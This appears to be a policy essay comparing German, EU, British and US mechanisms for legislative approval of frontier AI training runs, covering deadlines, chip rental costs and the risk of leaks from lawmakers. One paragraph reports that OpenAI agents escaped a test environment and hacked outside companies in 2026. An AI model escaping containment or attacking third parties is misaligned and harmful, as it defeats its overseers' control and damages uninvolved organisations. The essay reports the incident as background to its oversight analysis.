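Annette Lehnigk-Emden, then head of the military procurement agency, reopened the debate over the €25 million threshold in August 2025, according to Table.Media's *25 million euro threshold* (2025). The figure has hardly changed since 1981, when it was 50 million Deutschmarks (about €25.6 million), so inflation has brought smaller and smaller purchases under the rule. A fixed compute threshold would have the same problem as chips get cheaper.

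The governing parties' coalition agreement proposed a higher threshold, but attempts to raise it have failed. A law to speed up military procurement took effect on 14 February 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields, and the committee has continued to decide contracts above €25 million. In September Thomas Röwekamp, the Christian Democrat who chairs the Defence Committee, proposed abolishing the submissions altogether. He wants parliament to take part earlier in the process, according to *Röwekamp will Beschaffungsvorlagen abschaffen* (2026), and to create a parliamentary body to oversee defence planning.

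The record for 2026 gives the complaint only limited support. The fuel containers were delayed by about two months and the frigates by a few days. A much larger delay, to an order for Boxer armoured vehicles worth just over €20 billion, arose before the contract reached the committee, because the manufacturer and the government were still negotiating. However, officials may spend months preparing papers that they expect the committee to criticise in detail, and a count of sittings would not include that time.

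Legislators would also find Röwekamp's exchange tempting for AI. By joining the planning of a government cluster, they could influence its design while it was still easy to change, but they would give up the power to stop a finished contract. The present rule covers only defence ministry purchases, so it would apply to a large military AI contract but not to a privately funded training run.

### Consent to armed deployments

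Germany's rule on sending troops abroad is closer to a permit for a training run, because it controls the activity itself and not just its funding. The Federal Constitutional Court derived the rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law, the *Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2005), sets out the procedure.

The German government must ask the Bundestag for consent before a military deployment starts. Its request states the mission, the area, the legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the planned duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its consent later. A law on AI training could use the same form, with a limit on computing operations instead of soldiers.

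Small deployments get a simplified procedure. The government explains why the mission is minor, and the Bundestag's president sends the request to the party leaders, the senior members of the foreign affairs and defence committees, and then all members. The law treats the Bundestag as having consented unless a party group or 5 per cent of members ask for a debate within seven days. Larger missions need its express consent. A similar procedure could suit an AI training run that repeats an approved design with slightly more computation, as long as a small minority of members could still force a vote.

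The government can begin a deployment before the Bundestag consents if danger is imminent, or if a public debate would endanger people awaiting rescue. It must still inform the Bundestag and request its consent without delay, and it must end the deployment if the Bundestag refuses.

The Federal Constitutional Court considered this exception in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015), after German military aircraft flew 132 people out of Libya in February 2011. The court confirmed that the government can order such a mission provisionally but must withdraw the troops if the Bundestag asks. If the mission ends before the Bundestag can vote, the government must give the Bundestag a full account but does not need its approval afterwards.

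That gap would matter more for AI because Parliament can recall soldiers, but withdrawing a finished model means deleting every copy. This is another reason to cap the computation allowed in an emergency.

### The nine-member panel for the euro rescue

Neither German procedure lets a few members decide alone. The Bundestag tried delegating decisions to a small group of members during the euro crisis, but the Federal Constitutional Court blocked most of that delegation.

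In 2010 the euro countries created a rescue fund, the European Financial Stability Facility, which borrowed money on the markets with government guarantees and lent it to states in trouble. A German law of October 2011 raised Germany's share of the guarantees to about €211 billion. Germany's representative in the fund generally needed the Bundestag's consent to a decision, but in urgent or confidential cases a new panel would decide in the Bundestag's place. The Bundestag chose the panel's nine members from the 41 members of its Budget Committee.

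The law presumed that emergency measures to stop the crisis from spreading were urgent or confidential. For other measures, the government could assert urgency or confidentiality, but the panel could overrule it by majority and send the decision to the full Bundestag. Two members of the Bundestag sued the day after it elected the panel, and the court suspended the panel's powers that day.

The judgment came on 28 February 2012. According to the court's press release, *Application in Organstreit proceedings regarding the Bundestag's right of participation/EFSF successful* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2012), the judges started from the principle that the Bundestag decides on the budget through all its members. Every member represents the whole people and has an equal right to take part. A law can exclude most of them only to protect another interest of constitutional rank, and only as far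 as necessary. The judges counted parliament's ability to function as such an interest, so they accepted that urgency or secrecy might sometimes justify leaving a decision to a smaller body.

They then found that urgency did not justify this one. Nobody had shown why the panel had to be as small as possible, and the convenience of calling nine people together was not enough. The members had no deputies, so a few absences could have left it unable to vote. The fund's measures also needed long preparation by the fund and the country asking for help.

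The court accepted secrecy as a reason to let the panel decide on one task, the fund's purchases of a government's existing bonds from investors (the secondary market). If investors learned that such a purchase was even being planned, it would probably fail. The court struck down the rest of the panel's decision-making power. It objected especially to the presumption of urgency or confidentiality, which turned a narrow exception into the normal case and gave the full Bundestag no effective way to check it beforehand.

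The panel also had to reflect the strength of the party groups as closely as possible, which the one elected in October 2011 did not. The court let the government restrict especially confidential information to the panel, but only while the reason for secrecy lasted. After that, the government had to tell the whole Bundestag, unprompted, that the panel had been involved and why.

### What a small panel could decide about AI

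A German law that gave parliament a vote on frontier training runs could probably not delegate all those votes to a nine-member panel. The usual reasons for using a small panel, urgency and secrecy, are weak here. A company has to secure chips, electricity and a data centre long before it starts a frontier run, so a larger body would have time to meet. A run can normally go ahead after the public has heard about it, and members could read the trade secrets in a secure room and vote in public.

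An order to stop a run better fits the exception the court allowed. Suppose officials discover that a company is training without a permit and want to freeze its chips. If the plan leaks, the company can copy its latest checkpoint to another country before the order arrives, just as investors who heard about a bond purchase could have bought first and driven up the price. A panel could approve such an order in secret and report to the full parliament once officials had frozen the chips. The panel would need deputies, a membership that matched the party groups, and a definition of an emergency that officials could not stretch to cover every run.

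All this is inference from a case about public money. The court relied heavily on each member's share in budget decisions. Permission for a private company to train a model is not a budget decision, so the judges might accept a smaller body for it. They might also object to legislators deciding individual cases at all, as Justice Powell did in *Chadha*. *Das Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, a legal study of the deployment law, finds that the Bundestag can transfer its consent to a committee only within narrow limits, which suggests that caution about committees extends beyond budgets.

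The ruling did not concern the 25 million euro rule. Under that rule, a full committee decides, and the whole Bundestag has already voted on the defence budget that pays for the contracts. An AI law could follow that model, with parliament setting the safety conditions and a yearly limit on computation, and an ordinary committee approving training runs within them. Any German permit would also have to be compatible with the EU's AI Act, which sets common rules for AI models on the European market and may leave little room for national rules.

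### A veto over the EU's compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Article 51 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, change this threshold as technology improves. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power granted in an EU law.

The Commission first consults experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, it notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Each then has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects before the deadline, or sooner if both say they will not object.

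The European Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members, not just of those voting. That is 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which means most member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If either objects, the old threshold stays.

If the Parliament's responsible committee does not propose an objection in time, a political group or a twentieth of the members can put one to the full Parliament. The committee therefore cannot block an objection by ignoring it, as a congressional committee often can.

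A majority of all members is difficult but possible to reach. In July 2022, opponents of a delegated act that classified some gas and nuclear projects as sustainable investments won 278 votes, short of the 353 they needed in what was then a smaller Parliament. But in September 2016, members rejected rules on information for small investors by 602 votes to 4.

The European Parliament can veto the rule but not an individual training run, because the AI Act requires no permission to train. The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, and the Parliament has no vote on that decision.

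The Parliament cannot rewrite the Commission's proposal or lower the threshold itself. If the Commission tried to raise the threshold, 361 members could keep the stricter rule by objecting. But if the threshold needed lowering and the Commission did nothing, the Parliament would have no delegated act to object to. Either the Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold at any time, but that would freeze the threshold until the EU passed a new law. Otherwise, the power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either of them opposes it.

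*Chadha* would make this arrangement invalid in the United States, but the EU's treaties expressly allow it.

### Britain's committee without a veto

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has much less power than the German committee, although its subject matter is equally sensitive. It oversees MI5, MI6, the signals agency GCHQ and some other secret government work. Its nine members come from both Houses of Parliament and cannot be ministers. The Prime Minister nominates them after consulting the Leader of the Opposition, and each House then votes on its own members.

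The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reviews the intelligence agencies' policy, spending and administration. It can examine some operations, but normally only after they have ended. The Justice and Security Act 2013, which governs the committee, gives it no power to stop an operation. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from it, and the Prime Minister can require it to remove passages from its reports if publishing them would harm the agencies' work.

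Timing is another weakness. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. Johnson did not clear it for publication before the December election, and Parliament then took until July 2020 to appoint a new committee, which published it. A frontier training run could have started and finished in those nine months.

Britain has no equivalent of *Chadha*, so Parliament could give a committee a binding veto by passing an ordinary act. It has done so for some appointments. Since 2011 the government has needed the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster. Parliament chose not to give the intelligence committee a veto.

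An AI bill would be the obvious opportunity to give Parliament a veto. A parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026, but Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Calling for legislation does not imply support for a parliamentary veto, since a British bill could, like most of the American ones, leave every decision on individual models to a regulator.

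### When the government's own party holds the veto

The main objection to giving a parliament this power is that a parliamentary government usually controls the majority, so most of the members who could refuse a training run would belong to the parties that wanted it to go ahead. Ulrich Thoden, the defence spokesman of Germany's Left party, makes this complaint about arms purchases in *Keine Militärausgaben in Milliardenhöhe im Blanko-Check-Verfahren* (Fraktion Die Linke im Bundestag). He expected the governing parties to approve more than 70 submissions without proper scrutiny before the end of the year, and accused the Greens and the far-right AfD of doing the same.

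The deployment votes support Thoden's general point. Wagner's *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* (2017) counts more than 140 of them since the end of the Cold War and finds that support grows from left to right, with the Christian Democrats most in favour. The Bundestag rejected none of the government's requests in that period. In November 2001, some members of the governing parties opposed sending troops to support the war in Afghanistan. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder tied the decision to a vote of confidence, which forced them to choose between accepting the mission and bringing down their own government. He won with 336 votes, two more than needed.

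However, two Budget Committee members from the governing parties blocked or reopened arms contracts worth more than €1 billion, including one for €600 million with the electronics company Rohde & Schwarz, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Harici's *German lawmakers block over €1 billion in defense contracts in procurement crackdown*. The two are Andreas Mattfeldt, a Christian Democrat, and Andreas Schwarz, a Social Democrat. Doubts within the coalition also delayed the frigates.

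These members support rearmament but object to the price or design of particular purchases. A committee can send back an overpriced contract without threatening the government, and the minister can return with a better one. Refusing a military mission that the Chancellor has promised to allies is a much bigger step. On this evidence, a committee with a government majority might well hold up a training run until the company completed its safety tests, but would rarely forbid one that the head of government had publicly backed. A refusal is still possible. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, despite the government's majority, and Prime Minister David Cameron accepted the result.

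The Constitutional Court's rule that a panel must mirror parliament makes it harder to give the opposition a veto, because such a panel will normally have a government majority, unlike the evenly split Gang of Eight. German law protects parliamentary minorities mainly by other means, such as the right of one party group to force a debate on a small military deployment. Members can also go to court, as two Social Democrats, then in opposition, did to challenge the nine-member panel. They won back the full Bundestag's vote on most rescue measures, although the government still had a majority there.

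## Whether a legislature can decide in time

Like the euro rescue measures in the German case, a frontier training run takes a long time to prepare, so a legislature that sat all year could probably review one without delaying it. But Congress is away for much of the late summer and, in election years, most of the autumn. A company that applied in August 2026 could wait one month or more than four, depending on whether the review period counts days when Congress is away.

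### How long runs take

Epoch AI lists training times of 95 days for GPT-4, 100 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. Its table contains no later run of that size. In a separate analysis of 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found that training times had increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, a run starting now would last seven to eight months, although the four models above show no growth.

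Epoch AI also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. It expects training times to reach that limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty range of August 2025 to September 2029.

New models appear more often than these figures suggest. *Plotting AI model release cadence* counts 13 major releases from Anthropic, 11 from OpenAI and eight from Google between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026, or about one every six weeks across the three companies. Some probably reused an earlier model's main training run, so a committee would see fewer applications than releases, but it would still have to treat them as regular business.

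### How fast Congress has acted

Congress can move quickly. Both houses voted to authorise military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and President George W. Bush signed the authorisation four days later. The Treasury sent Congress its plan to rescue the banks on 20 September 2008. The House rejected a version of it on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and a revised bill became law on 3 October, thirteen days after the proposal.

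Congress passed both laws quickly enough to fit within a 30-day review. But in both cases the disaster had already begun, the President was asking for help, and Congress was giving the executive more power. A vote to refuse a training run would usually come before any visible harm and against the administration's wishes. Haste also caused problems in 2001. The central sentence of the authorisation is about 60 words long and names no country, and presidents relied on it for two decades to fight in places that Congress had never debated.

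Despite alarm about AI, Congress did not act as quickly in September 2026. A group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson had already cancelled votes for the last two weeks of September. Under the new schedule, the House would leave on 17 September and return on 9 November, according to ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026). Even bills with deadlines had to wait. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) lists the annual defence bill and the renewal of surveillance programmes that had already lapsed.

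### A request on 1 August

Suppose a company has 100,000 H100 chips ready on 1 August 2026 and asks permission to use them for a 90-day training run. At typical efficiency, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3. The largest runs today probably use more.

| Rule | Earliest start | End of the run | Chip rental during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
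| No review | 1 August | 29 October | None |
| Decision by a small panel within 48 hours | 3 August | 31 October | $16 million |
| 30 calendar days | 31 August | 28 November | $235 million |
| 30 days on which the House meets, however briefly | About 26 October | Late January | $670 million |
| 30 days on which the House does business | Mid-December | Mid-March | $1.1 billion |

The last two rows differ because of pro forma sittings, short meetings at which members normally do no business. The House Republican Cloakroom (2026), the party's floor office, listed such sittings for 3 and 6 August, and its next schedule listed two more for the following week. If the House kept to two a week whenever members were away, its thirtieth meeting after 1 August would fall in late October. That pace is a reasonable guess, since the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Calendars, Final* lists ten meetings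 in October 2025, when the House took no votes.

Counting only working days makes the wait much longer. The House planned to return on 31 August, according to Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025), and it was still voting that Friday. Those five days and the four from 14 September make nine. Five more weeks of business were due to start on 9 November. If members work five days in each week, the thirtieth day falls on the first day of the fifth week. If they work four, they reach only day 29, and the company has to wait for the next Congress.

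Several federal laws avoid this problem by counting "days of continuous session", a count that pauses only when a house adjourns for more than three days. Pro forma sittings prevent adjournments that long, so under that wording the wait would also end on 31 August. If a law said "days in session" without defining the term, a company and a court could disagree by three and a half months about when the wait ends.

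The 30-day calendar wait has the opposite fault, because it ends on the day members return. They could not vote on the training run before it started unless their leaders recalled them early. Doubling the summer wait to 60 days, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would for chip sales, would have given the House nine working days.

The small panel is by far the fastest, but *Chadha* rules it out in the United States, and the German court would probably allow it only in narrow cases. Two days is also too short to read a technical file properly. A panel could decide that quickly only if its experts had already spent weeks studying the plans, and then the real review would have taken place before the company applied.

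### What the wait costs

At $2 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days. That price is out of date. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows longer H100 contracts rising from roughly $1.50 to $2 in late 2025 to $2.10 to $2.70 by April 2026. In November, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gave a median of $3.26 for reserved H100s. At that price, the idle chips would cost $7.8 million a day, or $235 million over 30 days. At the on-demand price of $3.92, the 30-day cost would be $282 million. The newer B200 costs $7.99 on demand, so 100,000 of them would cost $575 million over the same period, although a company would need fewer for the same run.

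These sums are large for most businesses but fairly small for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A 30-day wait at the reserved price would cost about what Anthropic spends on computing in just over two days.

The company could also use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments, or it could lease them out, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some developers already do. Starting later would also help a little, because Epoch AI estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. A company that kept up with the field for those 30 days could train an equally good model in about 82 days instead of 90.

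A review also loses the company sales and delays benefits to its customers, and both are much harder to price than the chips. On chip costs alone, a 30-day review would have to prevent a $1 billion incident, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe, about once in every four runs to pay for itself. Preventing a $100 billion disaster once in 400 runs would also be enough.

### Whether delay helps foreign rivals

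Opponents of review care less about money than about the race with China. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances in Congress, one of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want to limit the pace of AI development, and one of pragmatists in both parties who want to strengthen American leadership.

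In some areas the lead is short. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was six or seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capabilities. That model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. A 30-day wait would use up about a seventh of such a lead, and a wait until mid-December would use up about two-thirds. Waits can also add up. A company that trains one model after another, each for 90 days, completes four runs in a year, but only three if it waits 30 days before each.

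However, a company can apply before its chips are ready. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and Sarı could confirm that only 15 per cent of B200 listings were available in November. Anyone who needs 100,000 chips at once must reserve them well in advance, and could ask for permission at the same time. If the company in the example had applied on 1 May, its 30 days would have ended two months before the chips were ready. Early applications contain less information, because the developer may still change its methods and may not have finished testing its previous model. A law could require developers to report the size and location of the run months ahead, and their latest test results shortly before it starts.

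Both sides can find support in the 2026 debate over "pacing" automated AI research. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by Willison (2026). The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

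Axios describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone falls behind. A US law requiring a permit would solve this among American companies, because all of them would have to wait, but opponents can point out that it would not solve it between the United States and China. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want any measure to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries, and they warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and economic growth.

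Supporters of review can argue that there may be little time to act later. OpenAI endorsed the statement and said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi quotes the endorsement and argues that governments must prepare now or rely on much worse methods later. Fist and colleagues expect that if serious harm came first, the public would demand action and politicians might respond with crude measures such as a ban on data centres. The bank rescue suggests that Congress could pass such a ban within two weeks.

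The argument about rivals is convincing against a review that gets longer whenever the legislature is in recess, but much weaker against a fixed waiting period that a company can complete while it is still assembling its chips.

### What a decision before the run can miss

Even a timely decision might come at the wrong stage, because developers now add much of a model's ability after the main run, through reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that scores on its combined index of benchmarks began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Fist and colleagues note that people outside the companies still have a poor understanding of how much capability it adds.

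A finished model can also do more if its owner gives it more computation, either by letting it work on a problem for longer or by running many copies at once. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the underlying computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. A committee that judged a model by its training run could find the same model working on a far larger scale a year later.

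AI systems that do AI research are the hardest case for a legislature. According to Epoch AI, the value of the work coding agents did for OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month in the autumn of 2026. If that continued, it would double during a 30-day review and grow eightfold during a 90-day training run. Greater use of agents does not necessarily mean an equal gain in research progress, but a committee's understanding of how the company worked would be badly out of date by the end of the run.

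In the most worrying scenario that Fist and colleagues consider, jumps in capability as large as that of Anthropic's Claude Mythos would occur every week or even every day. No legislature could review those one at a time. They also think that full automation might only keep progress at its present rate, because computing power could run short or research could yield less for the same effort. They leave open how long policymakers would have to decide. They propose agreeing in advance which research activities are too risky above a certain threshold. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to move people and chips into safety work or into applying the models it already had. This suits a legislature fairly well, since members could debate the threshold for months beforehand and officials could then apply it in a day.

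### Stages, halts and a yearly total

*Approval in stages* would spread the decision over the life of the model. In the August example, the law might require one decision before training starts and another nine days in, after a tenth of the computation. A third would come before reinforcement learning, and a fourth before the company's own researchers could use the model. If each decision took 48 hours and the chips stood idle during each, the four would cost about $63 million, roughly a quarter as much as one 30-day wait.

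From the second stage on, reviewers would have test results from the model itself as well as forecasts. But Congress could not pass four joint resolutions about one model in a few months. It would have to write the stages and tests into law and leave the individual decisions to a regulator. Baird wants the government to immediately require independent reviewers inside AI companies. A 48-hour deadline would be more realistic for reviewers who were already there.

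Alternatively, companies could have standing permission to train, and an official could halt a run at any time. This would not delay a run that goes well, and OpenAI's pause in July suggests that a developer can stop at short notice. But an official who answers to the President may never use the power. A statute could make the halt automatic when a test result crosses a set level, and allow the run to resume only after a waiting period or a joint resolution.

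A third possibility is *an annual vote on each company's total computation*. Congress could hold the vote when members were in Washington, and the total could include later training and the computation that AI systems use for research. Members would struggle to choose the total, though. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so a Congress that renewed last year's total might allow the company only about a quarter of what it had planned. But better methods would let the company do more with the same total. An annual vote would also do little to separate a dangerous project from a harmless one of the same size.

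### When nobody answers

Each of these laws has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If silence counts as approval, the company gains from delay. It could apply on 1 August, when most members have gone home, and answer their questions slowly. Congress could start the review period only once the application was complete, but a regulator who disliked the training run could then keep finding something missing.

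If silence counts as refusal, opponents of the training run benefit, and so do leaders who want to avoid a difficult vote. The company then has good reason to apply early and answer questions fully, because each day without a decision costs it $7.8 million.

The calendar can also favour one company over another. If only working days count, a rival that applied on 9 November, 100 days after the company in the example, would probably finish its wait in January. The recess would then have cut the first company's lead from 100 days to about a month.

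The better default depends on which mistake is easier to correct. If Congress wrongly holds up a run, it can allow it the next month, and the loss is a known amount of idle chip time. If it wrongly lets one finish, the company may copy the model to many places before anyone finds the problem. This favours treating silence as refusal for the largest runs, but a law could use both defaults for the same run. If Congress did not act, the company could do the first tenth of the computation but not the rest. In the example, that tenth is slightly less than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, and the company could train from 1 August to 9 August. After that, it would have a strong reason to ask the Speaker to call members back from recess.

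## Leaks and the case for withholding information

Even a quick review of a training run requires legislators to see the plans for it. Presidents have long argued that Congress can't keep secrets, and the Trump administration has recently used that argument to justify telling members less about military operations. Members of Congress and their staff do leak, but the executive branch seems to leak much more in total. Legislators could also judge most training runs without seeing the secrets a thief would most want.

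### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

US aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025, and President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's programme. Within 24 hours the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, used satellite photographs to prepare a first assessment of the damage. Officials posted it late on Monday 23 June on CAPNET, a system for sharing classified information with Congress. According to Axios' *Trump to limit sharing classified info with Congress after leak* (2025), CNN, followed by the *New York Times*, reported the next afternoon that the strikes had set Iran back by only a few months.

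The administration said the assessment was preliminary and low-confidence. The White House confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the administration planned to post less on CAPNET, but Good Morning America reported that the administration had not publicly alleged that the leak came through it. The timing of the leak makes Congress a plausible source, although people in the agencies had the document first.

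Axios' *Leaks are a problem* (2025) describes members dividing mostly by party. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, asked what Trump was hiding. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the leak unacceptable but objected to using speculation about its source as a reason to cut off Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson blamed Democrats. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican and former FBI agent, said officials were often afraid to testify honestly because they didn't trust members to keep quiet. If he is right, leaks make briefings less informative even when the executive agrees to give them.

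The administration had also told Republicans but not Democrats about the strikes beforehand, according to PolitiFact. A general fear that Congress leaks would not explain that choice.

### The raid on Caracas in January 2026

On 3 January 2026 US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The White House briefed some congressional leaders only after the operation had begun, according to Michigan Public (2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that key members received a short notice late that morning. Trump explained the delay by saying that "Congress has a tendency to leak."

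Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a fuller defence when Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, questioned him. He said the raid had not been a realistic option until late December and depended on several conditions that might never have been met (Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*). That explains why officials could not give Congress a date, but they could still have told a few leaders that the plan existed.

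Rubio's other reason was the danger to the troops. But he also said that several news organisations had learned of the raid in advance, and he thanked them for holding the story (Bauder, 2026, *Trump administration thanks news media for keeping quiet before Maduro capture*). No lawmaker appears to have known beforehand, so the leak almost certainly came from the executive. Rubio told Coons that a Pentagon contractor was responsible.

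The public record does not yet confirm Trump's account of the source. In January a grand jury charged a contractor who had worked for the intelligence agencies with passing classified reports to a journalist, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*. The charges were unproven, and the announcement did not mention Venezuela. Trump said that a man who had leaked about Venezuela was in custody, but the Justice Department had not connected the contractor's case to that leak, CP24 (2026) reported.

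Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, complained that Rubio had misled him. Smith said he had asked whether the military build-up would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and Rubio had said no. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also said Congress should have heard earlier, according to The Daily Signal.

There is a strong case for silence about a short raid, such as the Tehran rescue. But the administration's restrictions have gone well beyond raids. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported in November that the sharing of intelligence with Congress and across the government had slowed and sometimes stopped during Trump's second term. It cited eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter.

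### Who leaks more

In the best available comparison, the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight leading newspapers in the first six months of 1986, and attributed 9 per cent of them, or about 13, to Congress. The committee never published its work, according to *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013), a study of how the government treats leaks. It also had an interest in the result, because the CIA's director, William Casey, was accusing it of leaking. The committee's Republican chairman, Dave Durenberger, replied that the Reagan administration had leaked more than any before it, and that Reagan himself had disclosed secret plans to aid rebels in Angola (Los Angeles Times, *Administration Security Leaks Criticized*).

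Congress's small share of leaks does not mean that each legislator is less likely to leak, because far more people in the executive know secrets. By 1987, 594,000 federal and contractor employees had signed agreements to let officials review their writing before publication, according to *Information Security*, a report by Congress's audit agency. If 3,000 people in Congress had access to secrets, and all leaks from outside Congress came from the executive, each person in Congress would have been about 19 times as likely to leak as each of the 594,000 employees.

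That estimate is crude, and it compares powerful politicians with clerks and engineers who rarely meet a journalist. Senior officials are a fairer comparison. In a Harvard survey from the mid-1980s, 42 per cent of current and former senior officials, nearly all from the executive, said they had leaked to the press at least once. Half of those asked did not reply, and the question did not specify classified information. Pozen also cites a study by the law professor Kathleen Clark, which he considers the most careful on Congress. Clark, who had to rely on anecdotes, found that Congress had disclosed classified information far less often than the executive, and that members were more likely to disclose it than their staff.

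Court records provide little evidence about leaks because investigators seldom find the source. The FBI opened and closed 85 investigations of leaks to the media between September 2001 and February 2008, and none led to a prosecution, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The best-known recent case from Congress is that of James Wolfe, who was the Senate Intelligence Committee's director of security for more than 28 years and handled the secrets that agencies sent it. The FBI questioned him while investigating a news story that contained classified information, and in 2018 a judge sentenced him to two months in prison for lying about his contacts with reporters. The case is less damning than it first appears, because the information about a witness that he admitted giving one reporter was non-public but unclassified (Justice Department's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced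 to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*). Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, left the same committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair. But Congress has also revealed real secrets, as when the press learned of the covert action money that Speaker Gingrich had sought for Iran.

Some leaks from the executive branch have been much larger. Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of surveillance documents in 2013. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described a coming attack in Yemen in a group chat that included the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom another official had added by mistake. The editor waited until the troops were safe before he published. In February 2026 a judge sentenced a former civilian employee of US Central Command to 24 months for disclosing classified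 information (Brading, *Former Army colonel sentenced 24 months for unauthorized disclosure of classified information*).

### The arithmetic of telling more people

Suppose each of the *n* people who know a secret has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The values of *p* below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

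| Who knows the secret | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 8 legislators, 1 per cent each | 8 per cent |
| 40 legislators, 1 per cent each | 33 per cent |
| All 535 members of Congress, 1 per cent each | Over 99 per cent |
| 20 officials, 0.1 per cent each | 2.0 per cent |
| The same 20, plus 8 legislators at 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| 1,000 people, 0.1 per cent each | 63.2 per cent |
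| 1,008 people, 0.1 per cent each | 63.5 per cent |
| 1,000 people at 0.1 per cent, plus 8 legislators at 1 per cent | 66.1 per cent |
| 1,000 people at 0.1 per cent, plus 40 legislators at 1 per cent | 75.4 per cent |

The executive's argument for withholding information is sound when only twenty officials know the secret. Telling eight legislators, each ten times as likely as an official to leak it, would raise the risk of a leak almost fivefold. If a thousand people already know, telling the same eight adds only about three percentage points to the risk.

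A frontier training run is usually closer to the second case. Hundreds of engineers may work on it, and the companies that supply the chips, the building and the electricity know at least part of the plan. Telling a full committee would noticeably increase the risk of a leak, but a leak would be likely anyway.

The risk of a leak also depends on how long the secret must be kept. If each of eight leaders has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the chance that at least one leaks is about 2 per cent over a 90-day training run and about one in 2,300 over two days. This makes the refusal to warn even a few leaders about the Caracas raid look hard to justify, although it assumes that every day is equally risky. A member who thought a raid was illegal might be far more tempted to leak it than an ordinary secret.

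That example shows why the assumption that people leak independently is weak. A controversial secret can tempt many people at once, and one leak can encourage others to confirm it. If eight people would always leak together or not at all, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 per cent, not 8.

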